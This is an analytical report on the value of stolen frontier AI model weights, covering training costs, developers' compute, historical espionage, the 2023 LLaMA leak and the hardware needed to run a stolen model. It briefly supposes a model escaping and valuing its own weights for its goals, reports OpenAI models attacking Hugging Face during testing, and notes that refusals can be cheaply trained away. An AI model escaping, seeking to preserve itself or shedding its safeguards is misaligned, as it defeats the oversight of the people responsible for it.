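"The cost of the model" can mean either its rerun cost or its rediscovery cost. The rerun cost is the cost of repeating the final training run when the recipe (the architecture, data and training settings) is already known. The rediscovery cost also includes the research needed to find the recipe. For OpenAI's 2024 models, the rerun cost was about $500 million and the rediscovery cost was about $5 billion.

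Both sums cover more than one model. The $500 million paid for several final runs, and the $5 billion includes research for later models but leaves out research from earlier years that the 2024 models relied on. The ratio is probably more useful than the totals. In the three companies' figures, R&D compute cost four to ten times as much as the final runs.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 is a rerun cost. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at these three companies, the rediscovery cost would be $25 million to $58 million. The training run alone cost 560 times as much as a $10,000 server that can run one copy, while rediscovery would cost about 2,500 to 5,800 times as much as the server.

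A company that started from nothing would have to hire people as well as rent chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax spent about a third as much on staff as on R&D compute, and Z.ai about two-fifths as much, although not all of those employees work on research.

Few developers start from nothing. Denain and Wu describe how a company behind the frontier can avoid some of the experiments by reading publications, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves or training on that model's output. Even knowing that something is possible helps it decide where to concentrate its efforts. For a follower, the cost of catching up should therefore be between the rerun cost and the full rediscovery cost.

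If followers save on research, final training runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for distillation. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share may also be due in large part to one expensive video model. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems fair.

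Both costs also depend on who is paying. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. Rijo reports that the company says short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anyone who had to repeat a large training run at short notice would face similar prices and might not find the chips.

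A thief with the finished weights saves at least the cost of repeating the training run, plus whatever it would have spent working out how to train the model.

### Compute at five leading developers

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers were using for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
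|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimates cover the compute each company uses, regardless of who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI get theirs from their parent companies, and Epoch AI excludes any compute the parents rent to others. Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents using their advertised speed on 8-bit numbers.

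The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its computing: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about three months earlier. It divides the power among the types of chip according to how much each one draws, including the rest of the server and other equipment, and converts the result into H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate. Over the two years, OpenAI's power grew about tenfold but its computing capacity grew about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

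Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity relies on a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI therefore allows for a larger error. It also assumes that about half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newer ones. Some support comes from two Amazon sites, which Epoch AI estimates supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rents other chips.

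Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. In 2025 it spent about 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI, but according to the memo, it had about three-quarters as much power at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but can't rule out a difference in accounting.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are also wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their enormous stocks of chips among the AI labs, advertising, other products and cloud customers.

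The five medians add up to about six million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by the end of 2025, and Google and Amazon make their own chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Legitimate actors as a group therefore have much more hardware than the leading developers use.

A developer could also run more copies of its model than its inference spending suggests. If OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were split between serving users and R&D as evenly as its compute was over the year, around 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving users and about as many were doing R&D. OpenAI could switch many of the R&D chips to running its best model, but this would delay the next one.

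## What a copy of the weights gives a thief and what it leaves out

A thief with the finished weights does not have to pay for the training run, but much of what a developer pays for is not in the file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting developers' methods, distinguishes between being able to use a model and being able to build one. Someone who holds the weights can use the model's abilities immediately, without further research. Methods can improve one model after another, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them.

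In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. Learning this technique before its publication would not have given anyone a model to run, but it could have helped them make every language model they trained afterwards more useful.

### What is in the file

Most importantly, the file contains the model's trained abilities. A model's skill in programming or chemistry comes from its weights, so an exact copy run with the same settings is just as capable.

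The file also reveals most of the architecture. It normally stores the weights in labelled blocks, whose names and sizes indicate how many layers the network has and how they fit together. Some details may be missing, and one participant in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* guesses that working them out could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years. The upper figure is for a design full of unpublished ideas that the thief would have to reinvent. The same participant recalls that Google's open-weight model Gemma took a fair amount of work to run properly, although Google had published a description and some faulty code.

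In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo is less worried about such gaps, calling the missing pieces "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That view seems more likely to be right for most thefts because, as Banerjee and the forum participants point out, anyone who can take the weights can probably take some of the code too.

Removing the model's refusals by further training should also be cheap, since DeepSeek spent only about $10,000 on all of V3's post-training. A developer's other safeguards, such as programs that screen users' requests, run outside the model, so the thief doesn't have to install them.

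### What the thief has to find elsewhere

Some of the missing parts are harder to replace than others, and a thief doesn't need all of them. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Missing part | Needed to use the stolen model? | Difficulty of replacing it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Yes | Low for a common architecture, higher for an unusual one | Engineers who have run large open-weight models |
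| Tools around the model | For long tasks | Fairly low | A small team of programmers |
| Later updates | No | Low for small fixes, very high for a better model | A small team for fixes, a leading developer for a new model |
| Training data | No | Moderate for public text, high for specially made material | A large technology company or a state |
| Training code | No | High | An experienced AI laboratory |
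| Results of failed experiments | No | Very high | A developer with a large research budget |

Serving software loads the weights onto chips and divides the chips' time among requests. Free programs can do this for common architectures, but a developer's own software may be far more efficient. A thief without the developer's software can get the same answers but pays more for each one.

The tools around a model let it search the web, run programs and keep track of a long task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these tools scaffolding and count them among the techniques that are relatively cheap and simple to apply. They warn that small teams could use such techniques to get much more out of publicly available models, and the same should be true of a stolen one. A thief's replacement tools may still work less well than the originals if the developer trained the model to use particular tools.

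The thief also gets only the model as it was on the day of the theft. They can fine-tune it on newer documents or connect it to a search engine, but they don't get the developer's next model.

The training data, training code and experimental results matter to a thief who wants to build a successor. Nevo mentions a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more than ten terabytes of data. A large company could collect much of that from public sources, but would have more trouble replacing material created specifically for training, such as Xiaomi's 100,000 programming tasks. The stolen model could write some of the replacements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the code for a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines.

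Failed experiments are probably the hardest to replace, because researchers learn from them which ideas aren't worth spending money on. The weights reflect the developer's final choices but contain almost no information about the ones it rejected. This knowledge is a large part of what developers get from R&D compute beyond the final training runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite an estimate that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware, about 90 times the cost of V3's training run. The comparison exaggerates the cost of the research behind V3, because the hardware served other projects too, but a thief who copied V3 would have acquired none of that research.

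### Stolen designs and the skill to use them

Countries have long stolen each other's technology, often with disappointing results. One explanation is tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy in documents or computer files. They define tacit knowledge as what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, such as how to ride a bicycle.

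*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a study by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi of how countries learned to build nuclear weapons. The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 thought the design work would be easy once they had the nuclear material, and the first plan provided for 18 scientists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because the practical engineering was much harder than expected. Decades later, American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put the necessary judgement into a secret textbook and given up.

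The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known test of what stolen documents are worth. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*). Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

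Britain had documents and more than twenty scientists from its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom helped write a manual from memory. According to MacKenzie, the British still needed five years. They had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for all their atomic work, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

However, "as long as the original" does not mean that the espionage was useless, since the Soviet Union was poorer and had just lost more than 26 million people in the war. Estimates of the time it saved range from months to about two years:

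- In November 1950 Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had speeded up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together.
- The historian David Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved "months or even years", as the Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports.

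If espionage saved one to two years, the work would have taken five or six years without it, so spying shortened the work by a fifth to a third.

Lack of materials seems to have held the Soviet bomb project back at least as much as lack of knowledge did. Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Khariton and a colleague had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which the project leader estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Holloway also thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly.

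Almost every country in MacKenzie and Spinardi's study had to produce its nuclear material while it was designing the weapon, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that the American designers had a motive to stress that their judgement was irreplaceable, because governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests.

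*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become harder to copy because they are so much more complex. Before the First World War, Germany managed to build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has had more trouble matching American stealth fighters, although Gilli and Gilli say that Chinese hackers gained access to about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for those aircraft (quoted in The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology*, 2023).

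In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the two researchers explain that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to make a material, and that a tiny flaw in one part of a machine with hundreds of thousands of parts can cause a disaster. They said China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. They may underrate how fast imitators learn. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away, three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began a large war in which drones became one of the main weapons.

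### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

The history is a good guide to what would happen if a thief tried to build the next model. The thief would have a finished model but not the methods used to make it, and would have to repeat much of the research. The supply of chips would limit the thief much as the supply of uranium limited the Soviet Union.

The theft of aircraft designs is a poor guide to what happens when a thief uses a stolen model. A thief with fifty terabytes of aircraft designs still has to build the aircraft, while the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model are the finished product, ready to run on suitable hardware. MacKenzie remarks that copying a computer program is much easier than writing one, and weights are like programs in this respect.

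Copies of weights are also identical, whereas two weapons built to the same design always differ slightly. MacKenzie describes how batches of material vary, suppliers go out of business and workers fill gaps in the instructions from experience, so designers have to judge whether the differences matter. A thief who sets up a model wrongly gets bad text and can try again, while a mistake in an engine may destroy the engine.

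Weights count as explicit knowledge under Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition because a computer file can hold them. But the skills they contain are more like tacit knowledge. A model's skill at finding errors in a program, for example, comes from practice, and its developer could not write it down as instructions. Training stores that skill in a form that anyone can copy, which no weapons laboratory could do with its designers' judgement.

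The thief still needs some skilled people to run a large model. Iraq bought a great deal of equipment for its nuclear programme before 1991 but, according to MacKenzie, lacked the personnel to use it well. Expertise in running models is much easier to find than expertise in weapons design. By one insider's count, the United States had only about fifty good weapons designers in the late 1980s, whereas anybody with enough hardware can practise on open-weight models.

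### Seven reasons to want a copy

Banerjee lists seven possible uses for stolen weights, but argues against the first two, selling access and learning research methods. (A commenter asked whether these weren't reasons *not* to steal a model.)

Banerjee argues that the developer's scale lets it undercut a thief who sells access to a stolen model. DeepSeek's figures for R1 show why avoiding the training cost doesn't help the thief much. DeepSeek's list price was $2.19 per million output tokens, and its running cost was 52 cents. A thief whose running cost was twice as high could charge $1.50 and still make money. But DeepSeek could then cut its price to 80 cents, which would cover its own running cost but not the thief's. The cut would make sense even if it didn't recover the training cost, because DeepSeek has already spent that money.

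Banerjee considers one exception, an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale. Even then, the developer could release its own best model and use its larger scale to outcompete the thief, although Banerjee wonders in a footnote whether corporate bureaucracy would slow the developer down.

The argument is convincing if the thief runs a large public service, but weaker if the service is small, because the developer would lose more by cutting prices for all its customers than by ignoring the thief. A thief could also sell what the developer refuses to offer, such as a model without safeguards, and would then face no competition from the developer.

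Avoiding the training cost does little for a thief who wants to learn research methods, because the weights contain few of them. The saving matters much more for misuse of the model without safeguards, which Nevo considers the main worry. A group that wants to run a few copies for a crime or an attack could perhaps afford the hardware but could never have paid for the training.

A thief who sells the weights saves the buyer the cost of training a model. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, would be interested. Banerjee also doubts that the weights are worth that much, partly because a free model might be nearly as good. A buyer also wouldn't pay more than the cost of training a comparable model, unless the buyer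 is short of time or can't get the chips.

Early access to an unreleased model that speeds up AI research gives a state time as well as money. Developers would probably tighten security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance. Banerjee thinks it may not be worth using that chance on a model that doesn't help with research.

If the model itself escaped, no amount of money would buy it a good substitute for its weights, because a newly trained model might not share its goals.

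Publishing the weights gives the saving to everyone who downloads them and has the hardware to run them. Banerjee can imagine activists doing this because they believe in open software, but thinks a state would avoid it because being caught would harm its diplomatic relations. The developer could recognise its own model if, for instance, it had trained the model to respond unusually to a secret phrase.

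### Three measures of value

The cost of training a model is roughly what the developer paid to produce the weights, but it is often a poor measure of what a thief gains by stealing them. A criminal group with a million dollars does not save $500 million by stealing a model it could never have trained. At least three different amounts could count as the value of the weights.

**The developer's spending** is the easiest figure to estimate, and it can cover the final training run alone or include the research as well. It measures the investment that the developer no longer has exclusive use of after the theft.

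**Matching the model without stealing it** can cost the thief less or more than the developer spent. A follower can skip some of the failed experiments, and training methods keep improving. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a state that can't buy enough chips might be unable to match the model at any price.

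**What the thief gains over its next best option** is the amount that should determine whether the theft is worthwhile, leaving aside the cost and risk of the theft itself:

gain = (value of the stolen model's work − cost of running it) − (value of the alternative's work − cost of the alternative)

The cost of training appears in this formula only if the thief would otherwise have trained its own model. In that case, training is part of the cost of the alternative, and the theft saves the thief that expense. If the thief would otherwise have downloaded an open-weight model, the cost of the alternative is just the cost of running that model, and the developer's training bill doesn't affect the calculation.

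xAI's Grok 4 illustrates how far apart the three amounts can be. Its training run probably cost a few hundred million dollars, and xAI released the model in July 2025. If methods have gone on improving at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give, matching it in December 2026 would take only about a quarter of the computation. And if open-weight models are only a few months behind the best, as Banerjee supposes, somebody who stole Grok 4 in December 2026 would end up with a worse model than they could have had for nothing. The gain would be close to zero, or negative once the thief had paid for the engineers to get an unfamiliar model running.

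A copy might also be worth far more to a thief than the developer spent on the model. For example, a specialised model might cost no more to train than the $5.6 million DeepSeek spent on V3, but help someone determined to carry out a dangerous task that no freely available model could manage.

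## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and later leaks

In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, leaked onto the public internet. This is the best-documented leak of a large company's model, because Meta had published the training costs and many people who downloaded the weights wrote about what they did with them.

### From a limited release to an open one

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, which the company would grant case by case under a licence for noncommercial research. The Decoder cites numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without much questioning.

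On 3 March 2023, a user of the forum 4chan posted a torrent for LLaMA, a link through which people download a file from each other's computers. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said that some had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers.

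Meta also sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the files, including GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and models. Vaughan-Nichols (2023) writes in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* that Meta eventually gave up because copies were all over the web. On 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released the weights of a successor, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use.

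Vaughan-Nichols presents the open release as Meta accepting what it could not stop. Meta (2023) instead cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA and argued that openness helps outsiders find and fix problems. The company had also shared earlier language models with researchers. The leak may have hastened the decision, but Meta, unlike most developers of leading models, was already inclined to share its models.

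### What the weights cost to train

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues) reports how many chip-hours each model took to train on Nvidia A100s, the generation of chips before the H100. Multiplying those chip-hours by two hourly prices from March 2023 gives a range of training costs. The lower price is $1 per chip-hour, a rule of thumb that the programmer Willison (2023) used in *Could you train a ChatGPT-beating model for $85,000*. The higher price is about $4.17, an upper limit based on *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which reported that 24 chip-hours cost less than $100 at most cloud companies.

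| Model | Training tokens | A100 chip-hours | Cost at $1 an hour | Cost at $4.17 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 82,432 | $82,000 | $340,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1 trillion | 135,168 | $135,000 | $560,000 |
| LLaMA 33B | 1.4 trillion | 530,432 | $530,000 | $2.2 million |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 trillion | 1,022,362 | $1.0 million | $4.3 million |
| All four | | 1,770,394 | $1.8 million | $7.4 million |

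In May 2023 the software company MosaicML released MPT-7B, an open-weight model about the same size as the smallest LLaMA and also trained on a trillion tokens. MosaicML put the training cost at about $200,000, near the middle of the range for LLaMA 7B.

The table covers only the final training runs. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the models took 2,048 chips for about five months. If the chips ran the whole time, that is 7.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $7.4 million to $31 million. The final runs used about 24% of those chip-hours, close to the share of R&D compute spending that Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax.

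LLaMA was good for its time but not among the best models. Touvron and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and that the largest version, LLaMA 65B, was competitive with Google's PaLM. But GPT-3 was almost three years old, and OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, LLaMA 65B scored about 63% and GPT-4 about 86%. RAND gives a cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, which is at least 18 times the cost of training LLaMA 65B.

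The gap between LLaMA and current models is far wider. LLaMA 65B took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, by the 6 × N × D formula. DeepSeek-V3 took six times as much, and Grok 4 about 900 times as much.

### What people did with LLaMA by mid-March

A week after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. It used quantization to shrink the smallest model from about 13.5 gigabytes to 4. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running that model on a laptop the same night and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning.

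Others soon tried even smaller machines. On 12 March Artem Andreenko reported that the 7-billion-parameter model ran at roughly 10 seconds per token on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer that listed for about $55. The next day Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) reports that by 14 March somebody had reached one second per token on an older Pixel 5. It also mentions Dalai, a tool released that weekend that let people install and start LLaMA with two short commands.

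Training the 7-billion-parameter model cost at least 1,500 times as much as the Raspberry Pi that ran it. But at that speed a Raspberry Pi generates only 8,640 tokens a day, or about 6,500 words, while a single stream of DeepSeek's service generates that many in seven minutes. Training the model took as much computation as generating three trillion tokens (3 × D), which would take the Raspberry Pi almost a million years.

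LLaMA 7B, the model that ran on such cheap hardware, was also the weakest of the four. It scored about 35% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The 65-billion-parameter model takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and more than 30 at 4 bits, too much for most laptops. Two 80-gigabyte A100s could hold the 16-bit version. Willison gives a price of at least $8,000 per A100-class chip, so the two would have cost $16,000 or more, a small fraction of the cost of training.

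Another weakness of LLaMA was that it continued text instead of following instructions. Taori and colleagues at Stanford fixed this for the smallest model, LLaMA 7B, with Alpaca, which they announced on 13 March. They started with 175 handwritten examples of instructions and answers and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the new examples for three hours on eight A100s, for less than $100. Meta had used the same type of chip for pre-training, which took about 3,400 times as many chip-hours as the fine-tuning.

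In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had a stake in the result, and Taori and colleagues acknowledge that it was limited. They also report that Alpaca was especially prone to making things up. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974. The $600 paid for training the model to respond in the way users wanted, but most of its knowledge came from Meta's training run, and the examples came from a model that OpenAI had paid to develop.

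Some of this did not depend on the leak. Meta intended LLaMA for researchers like Stanford's, and hobbyists could also apply for access. The leak mattered because it let anyone follow the published recipe without asking Meta for access. Willison reports that the hosting company Replicate repeated the fine-tuning and published a tutorial within days.

Stanford published Alpaca's data and training recipe but withheld the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that careful researchers would respect Meta's rules while bad actors used the leaked model anyway. This is a small example of the legal handicap legitimate actors face, although here it only delayed a research project.

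### Predictions of spam and phishing

Many people expected the leak to cause harm. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", in a tweet quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or money, usually by email. Willison also listed romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalisation.

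According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, adapting LLaMA to unusual harmful tasks would take a fair amount of expertise, but using it to produce spam or disinformation would not. *Runaway LLaMA* was more optimistic, arguing that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had so far done much more good than harm.

Three months after the leak, there was little known harm. In a letter of 6 June 2023 published by the U.S. Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that LLaMA could help with spam, fraud and malware. They noted that it would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But the actual uses they cited were people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder and the online demonstration of Alpaca, which Stanford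 had taken down because of its costs and inadequate content filters.

Some of the predicted misuse did appear later, but the best-known early examples involved other models:

- In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing fraudulent emails. Its seller had reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021.
- The same month, the researchers Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of 1,140 fake Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts.
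- In an experiment from 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. In the group that received emails written entirely by AI, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The AI emails came from models by OpenAI and Anthropic.

These cases show that Ladish was right about what language models could do, but they do not show that the LLaMA leak made much difference. Spammers in 2023 could already use GPT-J for free or ChatGPT cheaply.

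The same cases are also weak evidence that criminals ignored LLaMA, because misuse of the model could have gone undetected, a concern The Decoder raised at the time. Yang and Menczer found the Twitter network because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals. A network running on LLaMA would have been less likely to expose itself that way, and Meta had no record of how people used their own copies. Nobody seems to have measured how much spam or fraud came from LLaMA, so its share could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

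In the clearest report of a state-linked user, Reuters said in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. By then Meta had been giving away newer models for more than a year, so the leak probably made no difference to the researchers.

### NovelAI and Miqu

The LLaMA leak followed a smaller one in image generation. In October 2022, attackers broke into NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and pictures, days after it had launched its image generator. The stolen files, which included the image model's weights, soon circulated as a torrent. Hobbyists ran the model on home graphics cards and blended it with other models.

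NovelAI had made its model by training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model released that August, on a large collection of anime-style pictures. Anyone could already download Stable Diffusion for free, so the thief gained NovelAI's additional training. That training was valuable to people who wanted anime-style pictures, but it accounted for only a small part of the computation used to make the finished model.

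In January 2024 an anonymous user posted Miqu, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French developer Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the connection within days and said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized version of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

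Mistral suggested that the poster might credit the company but did not demand that the files be removed. Less than four weeks later, Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, to paying customers. As with NovelAI, the leaked model was built from weights that another company had published, so the leak revealed only part of what had gone into the model.

### Known leaks up to December 2026

No theft or leak of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Their statement must refer to leading models, since NovelAI confirmed its break-in. No confirmed case seems to have become public in 2026 either, although several incidents that year sound similar.

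Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that in April a handful of people in a private chat group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They could use the model, but there is no indication that they copied it. Anthropic could end that kind of access, whereas Meta could do nothing about copies of LLaMA already on people's laptops.

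In July, Hugging Face detected an attack on its systems that OpenAI's models had carried out during testing. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this as an escape. But an AI agent can reach other companies' computers over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers, so this kind of escape doesn't have to involve copying the model.

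In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI laboratories of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers on an industrial scale, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Those answers could be used for distillation but did not include the model's weights.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that thefts have not happened. LLaMA and Miqu became known because somebody posted them publicly. An intelligence service that copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice because it would still have its own copy. The known cases therefore overrepresent people who wanted to share a model, compared with those who wanted to keep it for themselves.

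The record also does not show that the leading developers could stop a capable thief. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that recent assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic below the third of RAND's five security levels. RAND designed the third level to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the top two to stop states.

### How far LLaMA is a precedent

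The LLaMA leak best supports the premise that a copy of the weights contains most of what the developer paid for in training. People who had no part in the training had working models within days and could improve them for a few hundred dollars. But Meta had made this easier by publishing the code for running the models and a paper about their architecture. Someone who steals the weights of a model with a secret design might need longer.

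The case also supports the premise that running a single copy of a model costs far less than training it. Training the smallest LLaMA cost more than a thousand times as much as running a copy, even on a hobbyist's computer. The case offers no similar evidence about running many copies, which nobody is known to have tried with the leaked weights.

The LLaMA leak barely tested the premise that a thief can afford to run a stolen model on a scale that matters. Thousands of hobbyists each running one slow copy of a weak model could not do what one organisation could with thousands of fast copies of a strong one. Home hardware was enough to run LLaMA because the model was small. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 125 times as much memory as LLaMA 7B.

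The LLaMA leak is, if anything, evidence against the premise that a stolen model stays better than the alternatives for long enough. Two months after the leak, MosaicML released a free model of similar quality to the smallest LLaMA, and two and a half months after that, Meta gave away Llama 2. But MosaicML could catch up quickly because matching LLaMA 7B cost only about $200,000. Training a model to match a frontier model of late 2026 would cost a rival at least hundreds of millions of dollars, unless better methods had made it cheaper in the meantime. The frontier model's developer would also have much less reason than Meta to give away a successor.

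## What it takes to run a stolen frontier model

Unlike LLaMA, a current frontier model needs at least one data-centre server, so whether a thief can run it on a scale that matters depends on what servers cost and how many copies each can run. The best evidence comes from the Kimi models, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They are large, their weights are public, and many operators have published measurements of them. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

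### From a file to a working system

Chips generate text at a useful speed only if the weights are in their own fast memory. At 8 bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte. The cloud company Spheron lists eight H200s, which are Nvidia H100s with more memory, as the minimum for running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at that precision. Eight H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 128 free after the weights are loaded. Moonshot publishes K2.6 at 4 bits per weight. That version takes up 594 gigabytes on disk and needs about 640 gigabytes of memory to run, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer.

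Each conversation also needs memory for its KV cache. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts K2.6's cache at 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. A conversation that fills the full 262,144-token context would need about 9 gigabytes, so the free 128 gigabytes could hold about 14 of them. Spheron allows a more cautious 40 gigabytes per conversation, which leaves room for three.

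The chips also need fast connections. K2.6 has 61 layers, and the usual arrangement splits each layer across several chips, which must combine their partial results before starting on the next layer. Nvidia's B200 can send 900 gigabytes a second to neighbouring chips, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that network delays are still a critical bottleneck for fast inference. If the chips sharing each layer were in different cities, a delay of 20 milliseconds per layer would add more than a second to every token. A thief therefore needs chips in one place with fast links between them.

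vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* gives instructions for running the model on eight H200s with free serving software, and SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* covers newer Nvidia chips and several from its rival AMD.

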